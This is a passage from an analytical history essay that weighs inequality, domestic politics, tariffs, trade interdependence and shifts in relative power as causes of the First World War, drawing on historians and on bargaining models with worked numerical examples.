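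| | Lowest inequality | Highest inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth of men | 85% | 69% |
| Richest fifth of men | 87% | 61% |

Willingness to fight falls by about 15 points among the poor and 26 among the rich. (The paper gives 21.6 points for the rich, which is a subtraction error.) Citizens of unequal countries are prouder but less willing to fight, so pride is a poor guide to how people would behave in a war.

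Anderson and colleagues think the rich in unequal countries expect to pay poorer people to serve in their place. This fits the larger fall in willingness to fight among the rich, but it does not explain why the poor also become less willing. Answers to a hypothetical survey question may also poorly predict what people would do if an enemy invaded or the government conscripted them.

Polarization can weaken a country's threats as well as its army. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argues that when the opposition publicly backs a government's threat, foreign governments have more reason to believe it. When the opposition attacks the threat, foreign governments may conclude that it is a bluff or that the country could not sustain a war. A polarized country would then find it harder to get its way in a crisis.

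In Fearon's bargaining model, that weakness should lead to worse deals for the divided state rather than directly to war, because it leaves as much room for agreement as before. War becomes more likely if the two governments disagree about how much the division matters. In a dispute over a prize worth 100, where war would cost each side 10, the divided state might believe it has a 50% chance of winning while its rival puts that chance at 25%. The divided state would then accept no less than 40, and the rival would offer no more than 35. A rival that reads strikes and angry speeches as a sign of collapse could therefore start a war even if the divided state's leaders did not want one to distract the public.

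## Domestic conflict and the decisions of July 1914

Only a few dozen people made the decisions that led to war in 1914, and many of them left letters, diaries or minutes. Historians can therefore ask directly whether trouble at home influenced them. German historians long assumed a "primacy of foreign policy", meaning that states act abroad mainly in response to other states. Since the 1930s, others have argued for a "primacy of domestic politics", meaning that leaders risked war mainly to protect their own position at home.

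### The case for domestic causes

Eckart Kehr argued in a 1930 thesis on the German battle fleet that heavy industry and landowners backed each other's projects around 1900. Heavy industry wanted the fleet because warships needed steel. Landowners had little use for warships but wanted higher tariffs on grain. According to Kehr, both groups hoped that their alliance would keep the socialist SPD from power. The fleet antagonized Britain and the tariffs antagonized Russia, so the bargain helped turn both countries against Germany.

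Hans-Ulrich Wehler developed this into a theory of social imperialism, in which a ruling group uses empire, fleets or nationalism to hold off demands for reform at home. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, Wehler thought that business people, landowners, army officers and senior officials had allied to keep wealth and power from workers and peasants. They disagreed about much else, and expansion abroad helped hold the alliance together.

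Michael Gordon likewise thought German governments were "constantly tempted" to divert domestic conflict outwards, in a passage reproduced in Schools History's *Gordon (1974) on Weltpolitik’s domestic origins*. But he also thought central Europe would have been unstable whoever governed in Berlin, because the borders of 1871 left millions of German speakers outside the new state and millions of other people inside it.

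In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explained how bargains like Kehr's can leave every partner worse off. Suppose three groups each have a project that gains them 5 but makes the country another enemy, a loss of 2 for every group. If all three projects go ahead, each group gains 5 and loses 6. But no group will give up its own project, because it would lose 5 to avoid losing 2. In Germany, the navy and heavy industry had the fleet, the landowners had tariffs, and the army had a plan to attack France through Belgium. Snyder thought this was most likely where a few organized groups held power and ordinary voters had little. Such political inequality can be severe even where incomes are fairly equal.

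In books published from 1961 onwards, Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders had planned a war of aggression since a meeting in December 1912, because they feared for the empire's stability at home and abroad. This was the orthodox view by the 1970s, although historians still disagree about what the meeting decided. Even if Fischer was right about the plan, German leaders may have had reasons for it that had nothing to do with socialists.

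Arno Mayer, in *Domestic Causes of the First World War*, extended the argument to all of Europe. He thought that aristocrats, artisans and other declining groups tended to force a showdown before their position worsened, through either repression at home or a preventive war abroad. The most reckless policymakers of 1914 had close ties to such groups, and nearly all the loudest nationalists were reactionaries in domestic politics. Mayer also suspected that conservatives had encouraged the 50% rise in military spending in the five years before the war, partly to rally voters behind them.

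He warned that conservatives exaggerated the danger of revolution, sometimes deliberately. His theory could therefore hold even if inequality was not rising, so the period's flat Gini coefficients do not refute it. But it requires evidence that frightened elites saw war as a remedy.

### Nationalism and the arms race

Geoff Eley objected that the German elite had much less control over nationalism than Wehler supposed. In *Reshaping the German Right* (1980), he argued that organizations such as the Navy League had their own supporters and aims, and often attacked the government for being too timid. Ministers may therefore have faced pressure from nationalists they had not created and could not control.

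The pressure from these groups had limits. Hamilton and Herwig (2004) note in *Decisions for War, 1914–1917* that membership of the Pan-German League, one of the most extreme, declined steadily from a peak of just over 23,000. Most members came from the upper or upper middle class, so they were hardly the victims of industrialization. The Navy League claimed more than 300,000 members, but the government still moved money from the fleet to the army. According to Flanagan's review of *The Origins of the First World War* (2011), Mulligan thinks that even in Germany the public mood was "defensive patriotism" rather than excitement about war.

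The rise in military spending also has a simpler explanation than Mayer's. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, traces it to Russia's army reforms of 1910, which allowed faster mobilization, and to the crises over Morocco and the Balkans. Each power then responded to the others. Domestic pressure for arms grew, but mainly because these crises had inflamed nationalism. The German Defence League had 360,000 affiliated members, yet even the large army law of 1913 gave it less than it wanted.

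Before 1910, domestic conflict often constrained armies. The German War Ministry resisted expansion partly because it feared that a larger army would be less reliable for putting down unrest at home. Russia had to send several infantry divisions to the interior to deal with rebellious peasants.

### Who made the decisions

Hamilton and Herwig found that a small group, often five to ten people, chose war in each of the great powers. In Germany, the main figures were Wilhelm II, the chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the war minister Erich von Falkenhayn and the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke. In a passage that Pseudoerasmus quotes, Hamilton and Herwig report no evidence that Bethmann or Moltke shaped policy during the July Crisis to suit any pressure group.

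Several prominent businessmen and bankers privately argued against war. In 1911 the steel magnate Hugo Stinnes told the leader of the Pan-German League that three or four more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe. A week before the Sarajevo assassination, Wilhelm II asked the banker Max Warburg whether it would be better to attack before Russia finished rearming, and Warburg advised him to wait. On 1 August the governor of the Bank of England told David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, that the City of London was totally opposed to joining the war. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, admits that such evidence is anecdotal, because nobody has studied business and the war thoroughly across several countries. Still, it is some evidence against Kehr's argument, since heavy industry was one of the two parties to the bargain he described.

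This is less of a problem for Mayer's theory, because aristocratic ministers and generals did not need lobbyists to tell them what aristocrats wanted. The published record is also imperfect, because the German Foreign Office left some of Wilhelm II's revealing comments out of the documents it published in the 1920s and falsified others. But historians have since used archives, diaries and private letters, and Herwig concludes that research after Mayer has found little support for his theory.

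David Kaiser offered a compromise in a 1983 article on Germany and the origins of the war. He accepted that German governments around 1900 had pursued prestige abroad partly for its effect at home, but thought they had wanted easy successes rather than a great war. By 1914, in his view, Bethmann no longer expected foreign policy to solve his domestic problems. If so, social imperialism could explain some of Germany's bad relations with its neighbours but not its decision to fight.

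Harrison (2014), in *Myths of the Great War*, argues that the leaders in every capital acted on the national interest as they saw it, and thought much more about power, status and honour than about trade. German and Austrian leaders were not confident of winning, but they expected continued peace to be worse than war. Harrison sees a deeper cause in "unaccountable rulers meeting in secretive councils", and believes there would have been no war if German and Austrian leaders had had to listen to middle- and working-class opinion.

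This argument also concerns unequal political power rather than unequal incomes. It is plausible, but representation did not guarantee peace. The British cabinet answered to Parliament and chose war, and the SPD voted to fund Germany's war effort. A defender of Harrison's view could reply that both acted only after less accountable governments had started the fighting.

### Five divided countries

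Germany's main internal conflict was over democracy. The socialist SPD won more than a third of the vote in 1912, but the chancellor still answered to the emperor. In Prussian state elections, a three-class voting system gave more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax. Economic inequality was clearly a cause of this conflict. If it was also a cause of the war, we would expect German leaders to have hoped that war would weaken the socialists.

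Some conservatives hoped that war would strengthen the patriarchal order, and Ernst von Heydebrand, who led the Prussian Conservatives, reportedly said it would. Bethmann thought this was nonsense, according to the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler. In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (2012) uses this to argue against Mayer, since Bethmann feared that war would bring revolution. On 4 June 1914 he told the Bavarian ambassador that he rejected a preventive war because it "would topple several thrones". Some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote his July entries later, but the June remark comes from the ambassador's own report.

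Bethmann took the risk a month later anyway, largely because he feared Russia's growing power. The SPD influenced how he presented the war more than whether he risked it. German leaders wanted workers to believe the country was defending itself, and Russia's mobilization on 30 July made this much easier. Moltke had already told Bethmann, after the meeting of December 1912, that the stated cause of any war should unite the nation.

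Mayer's argument is strongest for Austria-Hungary, where domestic conflict had the most direct effect and was hard to separate from foreign policy. Leaders in Vienna feared that Serbia would draw away the empire's many South Slavs. Harrison writes that the foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, and the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, wanted a war with Serbia to assert the empire's integrity, although they knew Russia might intervene.

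But the main division in Austria-Hungary was between nationalities. Inequality made it worse where landlords and peasants spoke different languages, but a more equal empire would still have had to deal with Serbia. National divisions could also be a reason for caution. The Hungarian premier, István Tisza, at first opposed the war, partly because he did not want the empire to absorb more Slavs. Recent historians think leaders in Vienna overestimated the danger from their minorities.

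Russia had a record wave of strikes in the first seven months of 1914. Low pay and poor conditions were part of the background, although Mayer notes that many of the strikes were political. But the domestic pressure that reached the government's discussions in July came from patriotic opinion rather than from strikers. According to the finance minister's memoirs, the agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, argued on 24 July that parliament and the public would not understand a government that failed to act boldly.

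Fear of revolution gave Russia a reason to avoid war. In February 1914 Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, warned the tsar in a memorandum that war with Germany could end in social revolution. He was right, but his warning did not change the decision in July. The strikes also did not convince Bethmann that Russia was weak. In Riezler's diary, Bethmann describes Russia as a country that "grows and grows".

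Britain seemed close to civil war over Irish self-government. Protestants in Ulster had formed an armed volunteer force to resist it, and they had sympathizers in the British army. Religion and nationality mattered far more in this dispute than income. Inequality had more to do with the threat of a joint strike by railwaymen, miners and transport workers that autumn.

Neither conflict explains the cabinet's decision. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey and a determined minority won over reluctant colleagues, and their main concern was what a German victory would mean for Britain. Grey also feared what war would do to society. On 23 July he warned the Austrian ambassador that a general war could bring conditions worse than those of 1848, when revolutions had spread across Europe.

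French politicians disagreed about a progressive income tax and a 1913 law that extended military service from two years to three. The tax dispute was directly about inequality, while the service law was mainly a response to the growth of the German army. The historian Eugen Weber, whom Hamilton and Herwig cite, thought most French people opposed the longer service.

President Raymond Poincaré dominated French decision-making in July, while the Chamber of Deputies was in recess. According to Herwig, France's leaders feared failing their Russian ally. Poincaré kept troops ten kilometres from the border so that neither the French public nor Britain would see France as the aggressor. As in Germany, the government was trying to unite a divided public behind a war, which is different from starting a war to unite the public.

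### How a dispute over taxes may have encouraged Germany to fight early

Niall Ferguson also thinks the war had domestic origins, but he reverses the usual argument. He argues that political divisions kept Germany from arming as heavily as it could afford, and that its leaders gambled on war because they thought they were losing the arms race. In *The Pity of War*, he puts German defence spending in 1913 at 3.9% of net national product, compared with 4.8% in France and 5.1% in Russia. Matching the French share would have raised German military spending by almost a quarter. Tooze, in *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?*, notes that the major powers rarely spent more than 3–5% of GDP on their armed forces before 1914.

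Germany's central government, the Reich, could not easily raise more money. Hefeker (2001), in *The agony of central power*, blames two overlapping conflicts. In the first, the 25 states wanted to keep the Reich financially dependent on them, so they kept income tax for themselves. When the Reich raised tariffs in 1879, the states secured all tariff and tobacco tax revenue above 130 million marks a year.

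The second conflict was between capital and labour. The Reich relied on tariffs and on taxes on goods such as beer, sugar and tobacco, which took a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. Politicians feared that raising these taxes would win votes for the left, but many property owners resisted taxes on wealth, so the Reich borrowed. It paid higher interest than Britain or France and, after 1900, higher than Italy.

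In the 1994 article reproduced in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, Ferguson says that the Prussian Conservatives and the defenders of states' rights were the hardest to persuade to pay for more arms. He argues that the Conservatives, who are usually blamed for German militarism, made Germany weaker than it needed to be and its leaders more desperate by resisting taxes.

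Falling even slightly behind could matter for Germany. Ferguson, in a passage quoted in The Concord Review's *World War One* (2024), thought the important fact about the arms race was that "one side lost it, or believed that it was losing it", and that a small expected disadvantage could make that side fight. He was disagreeing with Riezler, who had argued before the war that as countries armed more heavily, a state would need an ever larger advantage before war made sense. The tax dispute made it harder for Germany to keep up with Russia, which worsened the commitment problem between them.

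This domestic explanation is clearly connected to inequality, because much of the dispute was about whether the rich or the poor should pay. But it is easy to exaggerate how much the dispute held Germany back. Defence spending rose from about 2.2% of national income in the late 1870s (0.76 × 2.9) to 3.3% just before the war (0.53 × 6.2). Hefeker's figures show defence falling from 76% to 53% of the Reich's spending as social spending grew, but the Reich's total spending rose from 2.9% to 6.2% of national income over roughly the same period.

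The obstacles were also weakening by 1913. Hamilton and Herwig report that German army spending rose by 105% between 1910 and 1913, compared with 21% in Russia and 8% in France. The SPD voted for the one-off wealth tax that helped to pay for the larger army, because the burden fell on the rich. Money was only part of the problem. Moltke told Conrad in May 1914 that waiting would reduce their chances and that Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower. Tax reform could have paid for more of the available German men to serve, but Germany's population would still have been smaller than Russia's.

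Ferguson concludes, paradoxically, that higher German military spending could have made war less likely. That depends on how other countries would have responded. Stevenson finds that the German army law of 1913 prompted France to extend military service, and Russia began a large four-year expansion of its own. If Germany had raised more taxes and armed earlier, France and Russia might have done the same, leaving German leaders just as afraid of falling behind.

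## Trade, tariffs and the politics of war

The German dispute over who should pay for the army was partly about trade, because much of the money came from tariffs. Other countries had similar arguments as railways and steamships brought in cheap foreign goods. Trade clearly changed what different groups earned, but researchers disagree about whether those changes made war more likely. They also disagree about whether trade as a whole helped cause the First World War or delay it.

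### Who gained and lost from trade

In 1941 the economists Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson worked out who gains and who loses when a country opens to trade. They divided an economy's resources into factors such as labour, land and capital. Under their theorem, trade raises the income of the factor that the country has in abundance relative to the rest of the world and lowers the income of the scarce one.

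Suppose a country has many workers but little land. A roll of cloth takes three days' work and the rent of one acre, while a load of wheat takes one day's work and the rent of three acres. Both sell for 40, so if competition leaves no profit, a day's wage and an acre's rent are both 10. Cheap imports then cut the price of wheat to 32. If the country still produces both goods, the wage must rise to 11 and the rent fall to 7, since 3 × 11 + 7 = 40 and 11 + 3 × 7 = 32. This happens because farmers who give up wheat release a lot of land but few workers. Rent falls by 30%, more than the 20% fall in the price of wheat, while a day's wage buys 10% more cloth and almost 40% more wheat.

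The political scientist Ronald Rogowski used Stolper and Samuelson's theorem to predict who would support free trade. Western Europe had plenty of labour and capital but little land, so workers and capitalists should have wanted free trade and landowners should have wanted tariffs. In Germany, however, heavy industry sided with the landowners. A rival theory explains this better by assuming that workers and machines cannot easily move between industries. Everyone in a threatened industry then loses, so a steel firm and its workers may both want a tariff on steel. The theorem works better over long periods, when people have time to move, as Prussian farm labourers did.

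### How higher wages could make Europe less secure

Trade might have made Europe less secure by making soldiers more expensive. Rowe (1999), in *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe*, starts from Rogowski's classification of countries and adds two assumptions. The first is that the more a resource earns in the civilian economy, the harder it is for a government to get it for the armed forces. The second is that governments cannot easily switch to whatever resource has become cheaper. Armies of the time still relied on muscle power to move around a battlefield, so machines could not replace many soldiers, and extra sailors could not replace a warship.

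Rowe's predictions depend on what each country had in abundance:

| | Abundant | Scarce | Harder to obtain as trade grows | Easier to obtain as trade grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Germany | Labour, capital | Land | Soldiers, warships | – |
| Austria-Hungary | Labour | Land, capital | Soldiers | Warships, weapons |
| Russia | Labour, land | Capital | Soldiers, including peasants | Warships, weapons |

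Much of his evidence fits the argument. Britain relied on volunteers and needed 34,000 new soldiers a year between 1910 and 1913, but only about 28,600 joined. The army's minimum height fell from 5 feet 8 inches in 1861 to 5 feet 3 inches in 1914. France could conscript men and paid a private about 1% of the average civilian wage, but pressure from the left forced it to cut service from five years to two. The number of French soldiers listed as missing rose from about 6,000 in 1902 to 13,000 in 1912.

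In the east, governments found weapons easier to get than reliable men. Austria-Hungary fielded fewer infantry battalions in 1914 than in 1866, although its population had grown by nearly 20 million. Yet its warship tonnage grew by 77% between 1910 and 1914, faster than any other great power's. A third of the infantry units in European Russia mutinied between 1905 and 1907, but over the next six years Russia almost tripled its spending on the navy.

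Trade also makes a country richer, but Rowe argues that this may not be enough to pay for more expensive soldiers, because governments spend taxes, not national income. Suppose trade raises national income from 100 to 110 but raises the cost of the same army from 10 to 12. The country can easily afford this, since it has 98 left over instead of 90. But a government that collects 10% of national income now receives only 11, so it has to raise taxes or shrink the army.

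In Rowe's account, governments dealt with this problem in ways that made Europe more dangerous. They shortened military service and relied more on reservists, who had finished their training and gone back to civilian life. An army of 300,000 can train 100,000 new men a year if each serves for three years, and 150,000 if each serves for two. But reservists cannot fight until the government calls them up, which gives an advantage to whichever side mobilizes first. Generals who doubted both the quality of their troops and their country's ability to sustain a long war planned for quick offensives.

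Because willing soldiers were scarce, governments promoted nationalism and exaggerated foreign threats to persuade people to serve for little pay. Rising wages meanwhile strengthened the socialists and gave workers more to lose from military service, so opposing the army became a good way to win workers' support. This made generals even less confident that their soldiers would be loyal.

On their own, expensive soldiers should make war less attractive, so Rowe's theory must also explain why bargaining would fail. He suggests that each government knew much more about its own shortages than about its rivals'. If a government thought it had reached its limit while its rivals could keep expanding, it had a reason to fight early. In a later article, *The Tragedy of Liberalism* (Rowe 2005), he adds that countries that struggle to arm also struggle to deter others and come to depend more on their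 allies. Rowe does not claim to explain the decision to go to war in 1914, and he calls his evidence preliminary.

He also does not separate the effect of trade from that of industrial growth, which would have raised wages anyway. This matters most for Austria-Hungary, whose foreign trade was only 16% of GDP, the second-lowest of 16 European countries, according to figures cited in *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu 2012). Its army was small mainly because a ceiling set in 1889 limited the number of recruits. Politics also seems to have mattered more than wages in Germany, which conscripted 53% of the available men in 1911, compared with 84% in France. The German War Ministry worried about socialists in the ranks, and France had a smaller population to draw on.

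Even if Rowe is right, his theory gives little support to the argument that inequality led to war. In it, armies had trouble finding soldiers because workers were doing better. If wages had stagnated while owners took the gains from growth, recruits would have been easier to find, and the theory would predict less insecurity. Capital owners in western Europe also gained from trade, which may have widened inequality there, but in Rowe's theory their gains matter mainly because they made warships more expensive.

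### Tariffs and military disputes

World trade grew by about 4% a year between 1896 and 1913, even though most major economies except Britain had adopted significant tariffs from the late 1870s. Mulligan and Levy (2019), in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, note that tariffs slowed economic integration but did not reverse it, because transport and credit kept improving. How much a country trades is therefore distinct from how freely it trades, and the two may affect the risk of war differently.

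In a 2007 article on the years from 1865 to 1914, Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney found, as Gartzke and Lupu report, that states with lower trade barriers were less prone to conflict, and noted that tariffs between Germany and Russia rose before the war. McDonald had suggested in 2004 that tariffs strengthen groups likely to support war, weaken those who profit from foreign trade, and give governments favours to exchange for political support. In *The Achilles' Heel of Liberal International Relations Theory?*, a chapter of his 2009 book, he stresses that trade expanded before 1914 despite extensive government controls on the economy. On this view, the war is poor evidence that free trade fails to keep the peace, because most of the countries that fought did not have free trade.

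A government that expects a war has good reasons to introduce tariffs, since they raise money and encourage farmers to grow more food at home, so the correlation does not show that tariffs caused the disputes. Gartzke and Lupu chose to measure trade rather than tariffs partly because they thought protection was "closely associated with the very forces propelling states to war".

Tariffs are nevertheless the most plausible link between trade, inequality and war. In a country with little land, a grain tariff reverses the effect of cheap imports, so rents rise and wages buy less bread. If tariffs also led to disputes with other countries, landowners powerful enough to secure them could have made their country both more unequal and more likely to fight. Inequality and conflict would then rise together even though neither caused the other. A tax that redistributed income from landowners to workers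 would not have removed the source of the conflict unless it also weakened the landowners' political power.

The United States complicates this account. It had plenty of land but relatively few workers, so tariffs on manufactured goods should have helped keep wages up. *Protectionist Empire* (Fordham 2017) argues that these tariffs still contributed to an aggressive foreign policy. Between 1890 and 1914 the United States acquired colonies, built a battleship fleet and intervened more often in Latin America and East Asia.

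Fordham's explanation is that American manufacturers wanted to sell abroad without facing foreign competition at home. Wealthy European countries would have wanted to sell manufactured goods in return, so American policymakers focused on poorer countries, which had few such goods to sell, and sought exclusive deals or one-sided concessions from them. This made it harder for the United States to cooperate with other major powers that wanted access to the same markets.

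If Fordham is right, protection can encourage expansion even where it does not favour landowners over workers. But his argument explains imperial rivalry better than great-power war, because the United States fought Spain, one of the weaker European powers, in 1898 and stayed out of the First World War until 1917.

### Did trade fail to keep the peace?

Many political scientists treat 1914 as the strongest evidence against the liberal theory that trade prevents war by making it more expensive. Gartzke and Lupu disagree, partly because one war cannot refute a claim about probabilities. They also point out that Europe's economies were not equally connected. They measure one country's dependence on another by the share of its total trade that it did with that country. In 1913 Russia did 45% of its trade with Germany, while Germany did 13% of its trade with Russia.

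Russia and the main western powers each did about 10% of their trade with each of the others on average. For the eastern powers, including the Ottoman Empire and the Balkan states, the average was only 5%, and the average value of trade between two of them was about one-seventeenth of that between two countries in the first group. Between 1871 and 1913, the highly connected powers in the first group generally settled their crises peacefully, including those over Morocco. Crises in the east often led to war, as in the Balkans in 1912 and 1913.

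The war of 1914 also started in the east, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Gartzke and Lupu argue that earlier crises had pushed Germany and Russia to support these weaker allies more firmly. As a result, whether Germany and Russia went to war with each other depended on their allies' quarrels, even though both had a great deal of trade to lose.

Mulligan and Levy think this division between east and west is too sharp, because the Balkan states borrowed on international capital markets and Germany and Russia were among each other's most important trading partners. The trade between Germany and Russia is especially hard for Gartzke and Lupu to explain, because if trade restrained governments, it should have restrained these two more than almost any other pair in Europe. They can reply that it did restrain them in 1912 and 1913, but then the alliances must have become much more binding within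 a year.

Hostility can also reduce trade. Serbia was trying to become less dependent on Austria-Hungary, which responded in 1906 by stopping imports of Serbian livestock. Serbia found other buyers, and trade between the two countries shrank. By 1914 Austria-Hungary had little Serbian trade to lose, partly because of this quarrel. The Balkans were also more violent for reasons largely unrelated to trade, such as the decline of the Ottoman Empire and competing national claims to its territory.

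Gartzke and Lupu admit they cannot show that leaders backed down in particular crises because they feared losing trade. Their comparison makes it harder to use 1914 as proof that trade does not matter, but it is only weak evidence that trade kept the peace.

### Food imports and naval rivalry

Trade can also make a country's leaders feel less safe if the country comes to depend on supplies an enemy could cut off. In *The First World War: An Agrarian Interpretation* (1989), the historian Avner Offer argued that this happened with food. Cheap overseas grain had left Britain dependent on imports, and Germany also bought some of its food and animal feed abroad. British admirals needed to protect Britain's supplies and saw a chance to cut off Germany's, while German admirals worried about a blockade.

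Britain's reliance on imported food gave it a strong reason to fear the German fleet. It could have grown more wheat behind tariffs, as Germany did, but its workers would have paid more for bread. Free trade in food therefore gave Britain more reason to arm, even though it probably reduced British inequality.

Food is less useful for explaining the timing of the war, because Britain had depended on imported grain for decades. Cutting off food did not offer either side an easy victory either. In 1912 a British defence committee concluded that financial pressure might defeat Germany, but only in a long war that would also damage the British economy. Mulligan and Levy find that even admirals and generals disagreed about whether attacking an enemy's trade would win a short, cheap war. Moltke, the German chief of staff, planned to leave the Netherlands neutral so that goods could still reach Germany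 through Dutch ports, so he evidently thought a war might last long enough for these imports to matter.

### States that lost at economic competition

Economic ties gave governments a way to put pressure on each other without fighting. Foreign investment grew from 7% of world GDP in 1870 to 20% in 1913, and France was particularly good at using its loans for political ends. In 1906 the French government would lend to Russia only if Russia supported France over Morocco. In 1912 and 1913 it tied further loans to the construction of military railways in Russian Poland. Loans to Balkan states often required the borrower to buy weapons from a particular manufacturer. By 1914 Serbia and Greece had received French loans, while Bulgaria was about to conclude one with German banks.

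The Moroccan crisis of 1911 shows how such pressure could prevent a war and still encourage armament. Germany sent a gunboat after French troops moved into the interior, and negotiations had stalled by the end of August. In September French and Russian investors withdrew money from Germany, contributing to a financial panic. Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, the German foreign secretary, softened his position soon afterwards, and the two countries settled the dispute largely to France's advantage.

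*Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, economics journalist Duncan Weldon's review of Mulligan's 2026 book for Engelsberg Ideas, says the loss of French capital forced Germany to back down. Mulligan and Levy's account is more cautious. Investors were already worried about an economic downturn, and the possibility of war gave them good reason to move their money even if no government asked them to. Germany also knew that Britain supported France. It is therefore hard to say how much the panic contributed to the settlement.

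Financial pressure can also help governments bargain, because a government that keeps up its demands while investors flee shows that it will accept a real loss. Gartzke and two other political scientists, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer, argue that capital flows can prevent wars in this way. If they are right, France would have learned from the German government's retreat in 1911, without the danger of fighting a war, that Germany was unwilling to accept such a loss.

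But a government that loses in this way may seek another form of power. According to Weldon, Germany expanded its army partly in response to the panic. This fits Mulligan's view that the governments losing out from economic ties turned to force after 1911. They used armaments, ultimatums and colonial war, and others then armed in response. He thinks that none of these leaders wanted a general European war but that their decisions together produced one.

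Unlike explanations based on inequality, this account offers a reason why the danger increased after 1911. But the timing doesn't fit perfectly, because Stevenson traces the arms race partly to Russia's army reforms of 1910, which came before the panic in Berlin. Germany is also an odd example of a country losing from economic competition. Its industry was booming, and in their 2019 article Mulligan and Levy count it among the countries that gained from interdependence, though less than Britain and France. They also note that many German economic and political leaders in 1913 and 1914 expected peace and trade to strengthen their country's position.

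They use this last point against the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that states become aggressive when they expect to lose trade. The same point also weakens the claim that Germany turned to force because it was losing economically, unless the generals and the chancellor were much more pessimistic than the businessmen.

Mulligan's argument is stronger for Austria-Hungary, which had important interests in the Balkans but could not compete with French lending there. It had less money to lend than its rivals. Sharing income more equally among its people would not have solved this problem, and might have made it worse if the rich had then saved less.

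## Uneven growth between the great powers

French lending, the German army laws and Russia's railways all mattered in 1914 because they helped some powers gain on others. Many political scientists think industrialization led to war mainly through such shifts in relative power. In their explanation, new technology spreads at different speeds, some countries grow faster than their rivals, and a government that expects to fall behind may choose to fight before that happens. This explanation does not depend on how evenly income is shared within each country.

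### Which powers gained

The late nineteenth century changed the ranking of the industrial powers:

| | Share of world industrial output, 1870 | Share in 1913 | Steel output in 1900, millions of tons | Steel output in 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 32% | 15% | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 13% | 16% | 6.3 | 17.6 |
| United States | 23% | 36% | 10.3 | 31.8 |
| Russia | 4% | 6% | 2.2 | 4.8 |

Most of the output shares come from Ding's *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021). The Russian shares and the American share for 1870 are League of Nations estimates from 1945, and the steel figures are from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987).

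Germany's economy was about three-quarters the size of Britain's in 1871 and 14% larger in 1913. A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state. Some scholars have therefore treated Britain's industrial decline as the ultimate cause of the First World War.

But the United States overtook Britain by far more. Its economy grew from 1.2 times the size of Britain's to 3.4 times, and the two countries did not fight. Britain gave way. In 1901, for example, it dropped its claim to a share in any Central American canal. Ding notes that research on power transitions has concentrated on Britain and Germany and neglected the American case.

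Organski's theory also focuses on the wrong pair of countries for July 1914. German leaders were then much more worried about Russia, whose industry was still far behind their own. Russia was not catching up in steel production. It made 2.2 million tons in 1900, when Germany made 2.9 times as much, and by 1913 Germany made 3.7 times as much as Russia.

### Why a declining power may attack

Fearon's commitment problem explains how the fear of decline can cause a war. A state might have a 60% chance of winning a war today over a prize worth 100, but only a 30% chance in a few years because its rival is growing. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the state. If it waits, its rival could expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and would settle for no less, which leaves the state at most 40. Since 50 is more than 40, the declining state attacks.

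The war still leaves both states worse off than a deal would. The rising state expects only 40 − 10 = 30 from the war, so it would willingly promise to take 40 later and leave 60 for its rival. But once it has grown, it can get 60 by fighting, so nothing would make it keep that promise.

If *p* is the declining state's chance of winning now, *q* is its chance later, and *a* and *b* are the two sides' losses as fractions of the prize, the state gains by attacking when

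*p* − *a* > *q* + *b*, or *p* − *q* > *a* + *b*

A declining state gains from attacking only if waiting would reduce its chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. In the example, its chance falls by 30 points and the losses add up to 20. If each side stood to lose 20, the total would be 40 and the state would do better to wait. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) reaches a similar result in a fuller model. War becomes more likely when the shift in power is larger or the declining state would lose less by fighting. If its losses would be below a certain level, nothing can prevent war, and if they would be above a second, higher level, it has no incentive to attack.

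The speed of the shift also matters. The example assumes that the rising state can offer nothing until it has finished growing. If it can hand over territory or money as it grows, and cannot easily take them back, the two sides can adjust to a slow shift in power through a series of small bargains. The political scientist Robert Powell has shown that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts.

A rising state may also start the war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) argues that a strong state may try to hold back a weaker one's growth to protect itself, and that the weaker state may then prefer to fight even though it would be stronger later. Some Germans accused Britain of encircling them, but Britain kept its market open to German goods until the war, which suggests that it was not trying to hold back German industry.

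### German fears of Russia

Germany planned to send most of its army against France first and win there in about six weeks, before Russia could bring its full strength against the thinly defended east. The plan therefore depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, but Russian mobilization was getting faster. With the railways that French loans were paying for, Russian planners hoped to have about 100 divisions ready within 18 days of mobilizing, only around three days behind Germany. A programme the tsar approved in summer 1914 would also have enlarged the peacetime army by nearly 40%, or some 470,000 men, by 1917.

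Russia could gain on Germany militarily while falling further behind it in steel because it had more than twice as many people, and railways let it mobilize them. A gradual improvement in transport could also change the military balance rather suddenly, because the German plan would fail if Russia mobilized a few weeks faster.

On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to the ambassador in London that Russia was not ready to fight now but would be in a few years, when it would crush Germany with the size of its army, its Baltic fleet and its railways. Later in the war Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told a liberal member of parliament that it had been, in a certain sense, a preventive war. He explained that the generals had said Germany could still fight without losing in 1914 but not two years later.

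Historians disagree about how much weight to give such remarks. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that fear of Russia's rise was the main cause of the war. Fritz Fischer and his followers thought that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and that talk of a Russian threat helped them justify it. Others think Bethmann took a calculated risk, hoping that Russia would abandon Serbia and fall out with France, but was readier to accept war if Russia did fight because he thought war would be worse later. Jagow's letter fits this last view best, because he also wrote that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany must not run away if the fight came.

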